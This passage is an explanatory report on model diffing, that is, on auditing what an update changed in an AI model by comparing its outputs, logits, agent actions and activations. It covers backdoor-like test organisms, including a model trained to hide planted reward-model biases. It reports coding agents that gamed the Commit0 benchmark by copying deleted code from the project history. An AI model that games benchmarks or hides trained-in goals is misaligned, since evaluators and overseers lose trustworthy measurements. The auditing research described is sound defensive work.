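| | Dictionary | Presents harmful or counter-intuitive advice as a simple, confident solution | 17.2% | 96.5% | 5.0 |
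| | Dictionary | Uses more connecting words such as "as" and "or" in sentences that encourage harm | 9.0% | 91.1% | 3.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume a female user | Language model | Often states invented information | 26.5% | 72.0% | 4.0 |
| | Dictionary | Gives shorter answers that stop once a thought is complete | 32.7% | 96.3% | 3.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview versions | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 11.4% | 96.5% | 3.0 |
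| | Dictionary | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters, which mark out tables | 9.2% | 95.7% | 1.33 |

Both methods found the risky advice, although nobody had chosen the prompts to bring it out. The language-model pipeline described it more directly, and was the only one to report that the answers had become drastically shorter. Sorting such a list by frequency can put an important finding far down, since the risky advice appeared in 17 of the 500 test pairs and the shorter answers in 413. Having three models rate how interesting each hypothesis would be to a practitioner did not help much either. They gave the plain statement about risky advice 2.67 out of 5, and the wordier dictionary version of the same finding 4.33.

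Neither method found the Gemma model's assumption that its user is a woman, although its answers plainly reflect this when somebody asks what to wear to a wedding. Both lists did contain real side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and occasional repetition.

To find out why, Kempf and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to reveal an assumption about gender, and only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. They then drew 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Judges found that fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger search, using the 513 most suitable prompts out of nearly 20,000, gave the same result.

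The judge was unreliable here too. It classified one piece of travel advice about Morocco as assuming a female user and another as neutral, though both recommended modest dress, "especially for women". But the main cause was the prompts. A single well-chosen question exposes the trait, so a targeted test would easily have caught it if somebody had thought to write one.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the most relevant of the three cases because nobody deliberately planted a change in it. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version with a preview from September 2025, then confirmed the main findings by checking the answers directly. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with formatted equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had documented neither change. Only the dictionary method explicitly identified the change in equations, while the language-model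 pipeline described the stable version as lacking advanced formatting.

The average accuracy of the hypotheses was above 87% for both methods on the two test organisms, but on the two Gemini versions it fell to 63.4% for the language-model pipeline and 72.3% for the dictionary. Many of the listed differences between the Gemini versions were therefore only weak tendencies, or perhaps not real at all, and distinguishing the two requires statistical validation. The raters also found little of interest in the Gemini hypotheses and gave several the minimum score of 1. This may be normal for an ordinary update, but it leaves only one test organism as evidence that these methods can catch harmful changes.

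The language-model pipeline and the dictionary method scored similarly overall on accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but the pipeline's hypotheses were consistently more abstract. Its average abstraction scores ranged from 3.8 to 4.3 across the three comparisons, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the dictionary method. The dictionary tended to pick out particular words and symbols, while the language model described the behaviour they were part of. A developer writing a release test can usually do more with "gives harmful advice" than with "uses more connecting words". But the dictionary's hypotheses for Gemini were more accurate on average, and a count of pipe characters is easy to verify.

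Kempf and colleagues conclude that simple language-model methods are competitive for model diffing. However, their dictionary method is also a way of reading text, so they did not compare reading outputs with examining the two models' internals. They think that access to the internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption about gender, but did not test this. They also caution that neither method has been stress-tested enough to serve as a safety audit by itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken present their crosscoder, the main rival method that examines internals, as a first step that needs rigorous validation and that complements red teaming and ordinary evaluations.

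### Comparing scores instead of answers

Kempf and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of the two Gemini versions. They looked for places in an answer where these probabilities differed most, and had each version continue from there 20 times. The continuations differed mainly in formatting. One version opened equations with two dollar signs and the other with one, and one marked headings with hash signs while the other used bold type.

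*Diff Mining*, the method that Kocher and colleagues introduced, also uses the scores, but neither version writes anything. Both read the same ordinary text, and the method records which tokens the new version favours more than the old one did. For a passage $x$ and a token $v$, the logit difference is

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{new}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{old}}(x)$$

By default the text is the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web pages, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position the method finds the 100 tokens with the largest increases. Call this set $S_{n,t}$ for page $n$ and position $t$. The method then counts how many of these sets each token belongs to:

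$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{1000}\ \sum_{t=1}^{30} \mathbf{1}[\,v \in S_{n,t}\,]$$

The bracket is 1 if the token is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The result is the 100 tokens with the highest counts. Kocher and colleagues call this Top-K counting, with $K$ = 100 here. The settings do not need fine tuning. In their tests on a small model, the method still worked with a few hundred pages, about ten positions per page, and any $K$ from 100 to 5,000, the largest they tried.

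One of their test models, which had been taught false facts about baking cakes, shows why this can work on unrelated text. On web pages about any topic, the new version raised the logit of "cake" at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. If the other logits stay the same, an increase of that size multiplies a small probability by about 19, so a word with a one-in-a-million chance of coming next would now have a chance of 19 in a million. Nobody reading the model's answers would notice this, but an increase at nearly every position is easy to count.

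The method can even recover something a model has learned not to say. Researchers had trained one model to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word, "smile". The list for that model included "selfies", "photos" and "emojis".

The most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted biases, a replica of a model that researchers had built for an auditing exercise. Its training had given it false beliefs about the reward models that score answers during training, such as that they prefer recipes containing chocolate, and had then taught it to hide these beliefs. A single pass over web pages produced tokens related to about a third of the 52 biases. "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one bias, was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 14.9% of positions, "Chocolate" at 12.5%, and "AI", the common theme of all the biases, at about 60%.

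This is an impressive result for a method that needs no questions and little computation, but "related to" is generous, because Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate", "aluminum", "math" and "Tech" mixed with entries such as "1", "XYZ" and "for", with "1" ranked slightly above "chocolate". The auditor would be unlikely to guess from "math" that reward models give higher scores to answers reassuring the user that mathematics can be difficult. The tokens suggest topics to ask the model about, but the auditor still has to find out what the model does with them. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as an early step in an audit. In a separate test on versions of the cake model, an AI agent given the token list identified the subject of the training better than one given the results of an older method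 based on activation differences.

A single list also mixes everything the training changed. Kocher and colleagues therefore tried a statistical technique that groups tokens that rise in the same places. On a model trained on two subjects, it separated baking words from programming words. It also produced a group of fragments in capital letters, apparently from the headings of the training documents.

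Most of these models had narrow training on a few subjects, which leaves a strong trace. For a Llama model trained more broadly, on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, the top of the list included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". These words fit the way a reasoning model writes, but they add little to what was already known. Like the dollar signs in the Gemini comparison, this result suggests that single-token methods mostly find changes in wording when the training was broad.

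Diff Mining also requires that the two versions share a vocabulary of tokens and that the person comparing them has the scores each version gives to those tokens. The developer has these scores, but an outsider using an API may get only the top few at each position, or none. The count as defined covers only increases, so it would miss tokens whose logits fell, such as "Sorry" in the earlier example, unless somebody also subtracted in the other direction.

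Logit-difference amplification applies the same subtraction while the model generates text. Kocher and colleagues describe it as exaggerating the difference between the versions, so that rare behaviours the update made more likely appear more often.

### Comparing what agents do

Many models now work as agents, carrying out a task through a long series of actions such as running commands and editing files. Comparing only their final answers would miss most of what they do. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares the actions of two or more groups of agent runs, such as different models on the same task or the same model under different conditions.

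Hodoscope splits each run into individual actions, and a language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. The summaries leave out names of files and projects, so that a search for a function looks the same in any codebase. The tool then converts them into embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together. For each point $p$ on the map it estimates how densely each group's actions are packed there. With two groups, the quantity of interest is the difference

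$$\Delta(p) = \hat f_{\text{new}}(p) - \hat f_{\text{old}}(p)$$

The tool marks in red the areas where one group is over-represented, and a reviewer clicks on points there to read the actions behind them. The reviewer has to judge whether an action is wrong.

With this map, the team found a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that its designers have deleted from a software library. One red area consisted of commands that the model MiniMax-M2.5 used to browse the project's history, from which it was copying the original code. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

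An automatic judge might have missed this trick, even though researchers already knew it from SWE-bench, another coding benchmark. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an example, the model labelled it a routine step, and identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 detected cheating better when the judge's instructions included six cases found with the map, but the stronger GPT-5.4-mini did worse.

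Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before finding the first clear case of cheating. They did this on Commit0 and on two benchmarks where researchers had already documented cheating.

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench (iQuest model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope's suggested order | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The same, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
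| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The method improves on random reading by a factor of 6 to 23. Surprisingly for a method built on comparison, leaving out the other groups (middle row) made almost no difference on two of the three benchmarks. On those two, the cheating seems to have formed its own cluster, dense enough that a reviewer would have found it without the comparison. The comparison was decisive on ImpossibleBench, where cheating made up only 1.1% of the actions. All these figures assume that the reviewer starts with the group that contains the cheating, so a real search could take longer.

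The tool can miss a fault that occurs in a single run, because it may not form a visible cluster, and a fault that is equally common in all groups, because it produces no difference. MiniMax-M2.1, an earlier model in the line, also lost points when the Commit0 maintainers removed the history, so it had probably been copying too. A developer who compared only M2.1 and the later model might have seen a weaker signal. All forms of model diffing share this second limit, because a fault that both versions have is not a change.

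### The choice of text is a hidden hypothesis

None of these methods requires a developer to name a behaviour, but all of them require a choice of text or tasks. That choice amounts to a guess about where a change will be visible. Suppose that prompts fall into types, that type $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the sample, and that the update changes the rate of some behaviour by $\delta_c$ on prompts of that type. The change in the whole sample is

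$$\sum_c \pi_c\, \delta_c$$

If the change occurs only on one type of prompt and the sample has none of that type, the sum is zero. For the Gemma model, the suitable prompts made up 5.7% of the sample, and fewer than 7% of answers to those prompts assumed a female user, which is at most about four in every 1,000 answers from either version. No clustering method would reliably produce a hypothesis from so few answers, however good its language model.

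Diff Mining offers the clearest evidence that the choice of text affects which changes appear, because Kocher and colleagues ran the same pair of models on different texts. One of the 52 biases is that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing the name of a colour. This bias did not show up on web pages, but on text in Spanish or in a mixture of languages, "color", "verde", "gold" and similar words filled the list. Another bias concerns writing probabilities as odds, and "odds" and "probability" rose towards the top only on school mathematics problems. "Kotlin", however, ranked fifth on web pages and 74th on the mathematics problems, and was missing from the top 100 on the multilingual text.

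A developer who runs Diff Mining on web pages assumes that whatever changed will be visible in the opening lines of ordinary web pages. A developer who uses WildChat assumes that it will be visible in single chat answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Both assumptions are reasonable, but each affects which changes the developer can find. A sceptic could say that discovery only replaces the problem of choosing the right test with the problem of choosing the right text.

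That objection is only partly right, because choosing a kind of text commits the developer to much less than choosing a behaviour. Someone who gives the models school mathematics problems need not suspect anything about odds. A developer can also list languages, professions and kinds of task fairly completely, which is far easier than listing every odd behaviour a model might show in each. The Diff Mining experiment makes this approach look a little better than it is, since Kocher and colleagues knew the biases and may have picked the Spanish and mathematical texts with them in mind. An auditor without that knowledge would have to try many kinds of text, most of which would reveal nothing new.

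Running a separate pass on each kind of text works better than mixing them all in one sample of the same size, where each kind has a smaller share and any change confined to it shows up more weakly. Separate passes are practical with Diff Mining, which only runs the models over existing text, but they take more computation in a pipeline where a language model has to compare every pair of answers. Both Kocher and colleagues and Kempf and colleagues suggest curating the text when an auditor already suspects something. The method is then close to a targeted test, although it still leaves open what exactly has changed.

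Sampling real conversations, as OpenAI's simulation does, instead weights each situation by how often users meet it, so a change that doesn't appear in the sample is at least uncommon in ordinary use. If 1,000 answers contain no instance of a behaviour, its true rate is probably below 0.3%. That is reassuring for a small product, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If each user asked one question a week, there could still be up to 1.5 million such answers weekly.

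Methods that examine a model's internals also depend on the input, because a model computes activations only when it processes text. They may depend on it less than output comparisons do, because two versions' activations can differ on a passage where both would write the same words. For example, if the Gemma model represents its user as a woman throughout a conversation unrelated to gender, that assumption could be detectable in its activations even if it never affects an answer.

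## Comparing the average activations of two versions

The most direct way to look for an internal difference is to give both versions the same text and subtract one version's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) turned this subtraction into a method called the Activation Difference Lens. Unlike the dictionary methods, it requires no extra training. Because it averages the differences over many ordinary texts, it detects some kinds of change very well and almost entirely misses others.

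### From a subtraction to words

Both versions read the first five tokens of 10,000 samples from a general pretraining corpus, which has nothing to do with whatever the update taught. At each of the five positions, the method takes the activation from the middle layer of each version, subtracts the old from the new, and averages over the samples:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{new}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{old}}_{n,j}\right)$$

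Here $h_{n,j}$ is the activation for sample $n$ at position $j$, and $N$ is 10,000. The subtraction removes whatever the two versions represent in the same way, and the averaging removes most of what varies from text to text. This leaves the shift that the new version makes regardless of the input text.

The average difference $\bar\delta_j$ is a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret directly. The logit lens treats it as if it came from the last layer and applies the model's own output step to get a score for every token. This is crude, because in a real run the remaining layers would have transformed the activation first.

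Patchscope, the other technique, runs those layers. The model reads a short prompt that repeats words in a pattern, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. At the question mark, the researcher replaces the middle-layer activation with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word for whatever the inserted activation represents. Words in the prompt can leak into the result, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank highly after all of them. A judge model then chooses, from 30 scales, the one that gives the largest coherent set of words. Different judge models agreed only moderately on the best scale.

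Researchers can also use the average difference for steering. They add it to the new version's activations at every position while the model answers everyday requests, using the largest scale at which the text still makes sense. One test model had learned to express a love of cats. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". Another had learned to give risky financial advice, and it responded to the same request with a line about tripling the risk to make returns.

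### What an auditor can learn from the differences

Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 test organisms, built from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact from 40,000 invented documents, for example that professional bakers set the oven to 450°F and use butter straight from the freezer. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or investing. Another six had learned the secret-word guessing game, and the last was the cat-loving model, trained only on number sequences.

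Minder and colleagues used Patchscope to translate the difference between the two versions' average activations into tokens. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the subject of the training, depending on the model. They found far fewer relevant tokens when they translated each version's average activation separately. However, the judge model that rated relevance was given the subject, which an auditor would not know.

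A second test removed this advantage. An AI agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model's training had been about, without any hints. It received the translated tokens and, for each of 20 everyday requests, one steered and one ordinary answer. It could then ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. A baseline agent got the ordinary answers but not the translated tokens or steered answers. A judge model, given the correct description of the training, graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. For most families, a grade of 2 meant roughly the right subject, and a 4 required some of the details.

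| Agent | Activation differences | Questions allowed | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | No | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat | No | 50 | 12% | 6% |

An agent that had the activation differences and asked no questions did much better than one that asked 50 questions without them. Access to the differences also raised grades more than any other factor examined in a statistical analysis that included a third agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two more judge models.

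Some of the figures overstate how well the method works. Minder and colleagues describe the gain in specific details as more than thirtyfold, but the baseline's 1% is less than one model in 33, so one more baseline success would have changed that ratio greatly. The weaker GPT-5 Chat seems to do better than GPT-5 when both have the activation differences. This may be partly because GPT-5 Chat's figures come from a single run, whereas GPT-5's are averages of five, and an average is less likely to reach 4 than a single whole-number grade.

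Most of the successes also identified only the subject. For example, the agent scored a 3 for describing a cake model as having learned technical cooking instruction and recipe language. A developer reading this would know to ask the model about baking, but would still have to find the advice about frozen butter. The guessing-game models were an exception to the general pattern. The baseline agent did very well just by talking to them, because their replies openly revealed the game they had learned to play.

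The agent was told to find the subject of each model's training, and all 33 models had one. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the agent would report a subject for a model whose training had none. A developer would need to know this before acting on the agent's reports.

### What averaging keeps and what it loses

The method finds these subjects because the training shifted the models' activations on nearly every text. Averaging dilutes a shift confined to a few texts, so it is much better at revealing widespread shifts like these. A broad sample of prompts similarly dilutes a change confined to one type of prompt.

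Suppose an update changes how a model responds to angry users. It shifts the activation by 10 on the one text in 1,000 that has an angry user and does nothing on the rest, so it adds 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 to the average. Suppose the update also makes the model slightly more likely to use cheerful language, a shift of 0.5 on every text, which adds 0.5 to the average. The first change is 20 times as large as the second on texts with angry users, but one-fiftieth as large in the average.

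A larger sample would help with only part of this problem. The difference between the two versions' activations will also vary randomly from text to text. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1 in the relevant direction (an invented figure), the average over 10,000 texts has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01, and the change in how the model treats angry users would be no larger than the noise. With a million texts the standard error falls to 0.001, and someone who already knows which direction to measure could detect the change. But Patchscope and steering use the whole average at once, and cheerful language would still make up nearly all of it, however many texts were averaged.

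Averaging can also hide a common change. If an update makes a model more formal on legal text and less formal in casual conversation, the two shifts point in opposite directions and can cancel in the average.

Using only five tokens also limits what the comparison can detect. Minder and colleagues looked at positions up to the 128th and found that later ones generally contained less information about the training, so the restriction lost little information on their test organisms. However, a change that depends on what a user has said by the third message of a conversation cannot appear in the first few words of a web page.

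A researcher can avoid this dilution by averaging only over texts where the change appears. Over texts from angry users alone, the average would show the full shift of 10. But somebody has to think of angry users first, so this method, like comparing outputs, depends on the choice of text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) ran several kinds of model diffing on the same models and found that comparisons of activations and of outputs both work only if the change leaves a trace on ordinary text.

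### Why narrow training leaves such a clear trace

A model trained on 40,000 documents about cakes can predict its training data better if it treats every text as being about cakes from the first word. Minder and colleagues suspected that the activation shift they observed was a form of overfitting, in which the model adapts to peculiarities of its training data at the expense of other text.

They tested this by removing the shift and measuring how well the model then predicted text. With $u$ as the average difference scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation of the fine-tuned model with

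$$\tilde h = h^{\text{new}} - \left[(h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}})\cdot u\right]u$$

This resets the activation to the old version's value along the direction $u$ and leaves everything else unchanged. If the shift is a form of overfitting, the edited model should do worse on the documents about cakes and better on ordinary text.

All three models did worse on their training documents after the edit, as predicted. A Qwen model and a Llama model also did better on ordinary text. Gemma 3 1B did slightly worse on ordinary text, but no worse than when the researchers made the same edit along unrelated directions. Its activations had moved so far during fine-tuning that resetting any part of them hurt performance. The evidence for overfitting is therefore good for the Qwen and Llama models but incomplete for Gemma.

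If uniform training data causes the trace, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false documents and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten false documents reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Diff Mining still outperformed the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio Kocher and colleagues tried.

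The models also learned the false facts less well as the proportion of ordinary text rose. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline with the smallest amount of ordinary text, but the model's belief in the false facts also fell, so there may have been less for the method to detect. Belief fell much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, whose trace faded even though they still largely believed the false facts.

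In the models trained on bad advice, too, the trace could weaken without the behaviour going away. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated conversations into that training, the trace weakened, though an agent could still use it to beat the baseline with 50 questions. The models still gave misaligned answers, and how often they did so depended far more on whether the bad advice was about money, medicine or sport than on the mixing. A faint trace therefore doesn't mean that a change is minor. The strength of the trace depends heavily on how uniform the training data was, so two updates with equally harmful effects could leave traces of very different strength.

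### Test organisms as evidence

Minder and colleagues present their result partly as a warning to other researchers. If a simple average over the first five tokens of random text can reveal what a narrowly trained model has learned, such models are unrealistically easy to interpret. The researchers recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of test organisms without losing the intended behaviour, though they say this may not remove every artefact.

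The warning also applies to the output comparisons. Kempf and colleagues' two methods did well on the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, and Diff Mining raised "cake" at almost every position on the cake model, but both models had narrow training of this kind. Such models are easy tests, so a method's success rate on them probably overstates how well it would do on an ordinary update. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't find the subject of an entire training set is unlikely to find an unintended side effect.

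Narrow training also happens in practice, for example when a company adapts a general model to one field. Minder and colleagues tested this with three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that accepts images as well as text. Other researchers had adapted these versions to medical, food or satellite images. The trace was almost absent, probably because the training examples differed more from one another. But the agent did clearly better with the activation differences and no questions than the baseline did with 50 questions.

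With five questions, the agent lost most of this advantage. It could send only text, so it described imaginary pictures to the two models and asked them to describe them back. Both gave similar answers, which often led the agent to drop a correct first guess. Asking "Tell me about this image" without supplying an image would have worked better, because the original model usually refused and the adapted one often described something from its field.

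### What this means for an ordinary update

In the study, the change most like an ordinary update is from a base model to its chat version. Minder and colleagues compared the two for three open models and found almost nothing. Neither the tokens nor the steered text was clearly closer to chat training data than the baselines were. The one apparent exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, with meanings such as "under the circumstance" and "on the basis of", but it was unclear whether the pattern meant anything.

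This step greatly changes a model's behaviour, so a developer who runs the Activation Difference Lens on a new version and gets no readable words learns very little about whether the behaviour has changed.

A mixture of many modest changes, like the adjustments that OpenAI combined in its GPT-4o update, is hard to identify with this method even if each change affects every text. Suppose an update makes 20 adjustments, and each shifts the activations by 0.1 at right angles to the others. The average difference then has a length of $0.1\sqrt{20}$, about 0.45, which might look like a substantial change. But each adjustment accounts for only a twentieth of the average difference's squared length, and a list of 20 tokens would have to describe all 20 adjustments. The list would probably be a jumble or a few generic words. Real adjustments also overlap, and two that push in the same direction would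 stand out more together than either would alone.

The method remains useful for finding a single strong tendency that the update has added everywhere. In another experiment, Minder and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on false facts with the original base models instead of the chat models that the fine-tuning started from, so the difference included all of post-training as well as the false documents. Across two models and five false facts, the agent identified the subject about as well as it had in the comparison with the chat models. The narrow final stage of training apparently had a stronger effect on the difference than the rest of post-training.

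A developer can therefore use the Activation Difference Lens to check, with little computation, whether one dataset or reward has come to dominate an update. Apart from the translation and steering, each version only has to process 50,000 tokens. The same result means that a dominant tendency can hide the others. A developer who finds one would have to correct it and compare the versions again before the average could show weaker ones.

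## Comparing two versions through a dictionary of features

A dictionary of features can separate the changes that averaging combines. In the earlier example, an update changed how a model responds to angry users and also made it slightly more cheerful. One feature could represent the first change and another the second, and a reviewer could read both. Sparsity also removes most of the noise, because a feature for angry users is inactive on nearly all other texts.

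A dictionary can reveal a change between two versions only if it has a feature for that change. Researchers build dictionaries for two models in several ways, and each makes some kinds of change easy to see and others hard.

### How a crosscoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites one model's activations as a combination of a few features. A crosscoder does the same for two models at once, using one list of features for both:

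1. Both versions read the same text. For each token, the researcher records a pair of activations, $x^{\text{old}}$ and $x^{\text{new}}$, usually from a middle layer.
2. Each version has its own encoder, which computes a provisional strength for every feature. The crosscoder averages the two strengths.
3. The crosscoder keeps only the largest averages and sets the rest to zero. The result is a sparse code that both versions share.
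4. Each version also has its own decoder, so every feature has one direction in the old version and another in the new one. The decoders multiply these directions by the shared strengths and add up the results.
5. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders until both reconstructions are as close as possible to the original activations.

Leaving out constant offsets, the calculation is

$$f = \text{TopK}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[E^{\text{old}}x^{\text{old}} + E^{\text{new}}x^{\text{new}}\right]\right), \qquad x^{\text{old}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{old}}, \qquad x^{\text{new}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{new}}$$

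where each $E$ is an encoder, $f$ is the shared code and each $d$ is a feature's direction in one of the versions.

Both reconstructions use the same strengths, so a difference between the versions has to show up in the directions. A feature that contributes a lot to one version has a long direction there, and a feature that contributes nothing has a direction of length zero. The *relative decoder norm* compares the two lengths:

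$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{old}}\|}$$

If a feature's direction has length 0.9 in the new version and 0.1 in the old one, $R$ is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, and the feature belongs mostly to the new version. If the lengths are equal, $R$ is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If $R$ is exactly 1, the feature is model-exclusive and helps to reconstruct only the new version's activations.

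Standard crosscoders almost never give a feature a relative norm of exactly 0 or 1, so researchers look at the features closest to either end. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average relative norm of 0.89, so even these still helped reconstruct Qwen's activations.

Two versions of one model normally split text into the same tokens, so their activations are easy to pair. Unrelated models may split it differently, with "1989" as a single token in one and as "198" and "9" in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken handled this by widening the window in each model until the text matched, then using the activation at the last token of each window. This aligned more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts.

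### Why joint training favours shared features

A crosscoder has a limited number of features, and training reduces the sum of its reconstruction errors on the two versions. A shared feature lowers both errors, while an exclusive feature lowers only one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a feature for politeness would cut the squared error by 1 in each version, and that a feature for citing copyright, a habit found only in the new version, would cut the new version's error by 1.5. If the two come up equally often, the politeness feature lowers the total error by 2 and the copyright feature lowers it by 1.5. The crosscoder therefore learns politeness first, even though the copyright feature reduces the new version's error more. To be learned instead of a competing shared feature, an exclusive feature has to reduce its own version's error by about twice as much as the shared feature reduces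 each version's error.

Joint training can also force a match where none exists. Anthropic compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary with no section for untranslatable words. Such a dictionary would list the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, under "disorientation", and an editor looking for new words would miss it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked for this bias on artificial data, where they knew which concepts the models shared. They generated activations for two imaginary models from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, and distorted the second model's activations to imitate a different architecture. Every crosscoder design they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

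### The dedicated feature crosscoder

To counter this bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Their *dedicated feature crosscoder* divides the features into three partitions, which for an update would be $I_{\text{old}}$ for the old version, $I_{\text{new}}$ for the new one and $I_S$ for shared features. In their main experiments each model had 5% of the 131,072 features to itself, about 6,550, and the other 90% were shared. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, becomes

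$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \left( \Big\| x^{\text{old}} - \!\!\sum_{i \in I_{\text{old}} \cup I_S}\!\! f_i\, d_i^{\text{old}} \Big\|^2 + \Big\| x^{\text{new}} - \!\!\sum_{i \in I_{\text{new}} \cup I_S}\!\! f_i\, d_i^{\text{new}} \Big\|^2 \right) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The outer sum runs over all pairs of activations. The last term, with $\alpha$ = 0.03, can make features that have stopped activating useful again. The old version's reconstruction does not include the features in $I_{\text{new}}$, so errors in that reconstruction do not affect them. The copyright feature in the example now competes for a place only with other features of the new version, so politeness can no longer displace it.

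The training data were 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from real conversations with chatbots. Output comparisons normally cover far less text. Kempf and colleagues, for example, compared at most about a million tokens from each model. Crosscoders can use more because the models only have to process existing text, without generating any.

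On the artificial data, the dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder. The gap was widest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is probably the case in real models. The dedicated design also produced more false positives, which Jiralerspong and Bricken accept because missing a fault is worse for a safety reviewer than following a false lead.

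Real models come without an answer key, and the relative decoder norm is no help here, since it is 1 or 0 by construction for every feature in a reserved partition. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity by another route:

1. They trained a separate linear map that translates directions in one model's activations into the other's as well as possible, without using the crosscoder.
2. They steered the first model with a feature and the second with the translated feature, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
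3. A judge model rated how similar the two effects were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature whose effect does not carry over at all scores 5.

For example, one feature that scores 5 made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Features from the reserved partitions clustered at 5, while many of the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder scored 1. Reserving the partitions did not seem to worsen reconstruction, since both designs explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations.

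A high score means only that a feature does not translate. Features for hiking trails and for installing software on Linux also scored 5, though they are not relevant to a safety review.

### Training a dictionary on the differences

Two versions of one model offer a simpler option. Their activations have the same length, and the numbers in the same positions still mean roughly the same thing, so a researcher can subtract one from the other at each token and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result:

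$$x^{\text{new}} - x^{\text{old}} \approx b + g_1 e_1 + g_2 e_2 + \dots + g_F e_F$$

Each $e$ is now a direction of change, and each $g$ is the strength of that change at one token. Anything the two versions represent identically subtracts to zero, so the whole dictionary can describe what the update changed. The Activation Difference Lens also subtracts one version's activations from the other's, but it then averages the differences. Without that averaging, a shift that occurs on one text in 1,000 can have its own feature.

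A difference dictionary also shows changes in a feature's strength. Suppose both versions have a refusal feature with the same direction, but on some requests its strength is 3 in the old version and 5 in the new one. Subtraction leaves 2 units of refusal, which the dictionary can learn as a feature. In a crosscoder, the feature's relative norm would be 5 ÷ (5 + 3), or about 0.63, and a reviewer looking for exclusive features would overlook it.

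A difference dictionary has limits too. It can't compare Llama with Qwen, because the numbers in their activations don't correspond. It also doesn't distinguish a new direction from an old one that the new version uses more, unless someone compares the result with a dictionary of the old version. Training usually moves a model's activations a little everywhere, so the dictionary may use some of its features for small shifts that don't affect behaviour. Early experiments compared the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 2B, which differ much more than a model and its next update usually do.

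### What crosscoders found in open models

Jiralerspong and Bricken used their dedicated feature crosscoder to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They automatically screened thousands of candidate features, then steered the models with those that looked most relevant. Neither pair is two versions of the same model, but the results show what kind of finding a dictionary can produce.

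| Feature | Found only in | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3-8B, and again in the DeepSeek model | Strongly pro-government answers | The model discusses subjects it normally avoids |
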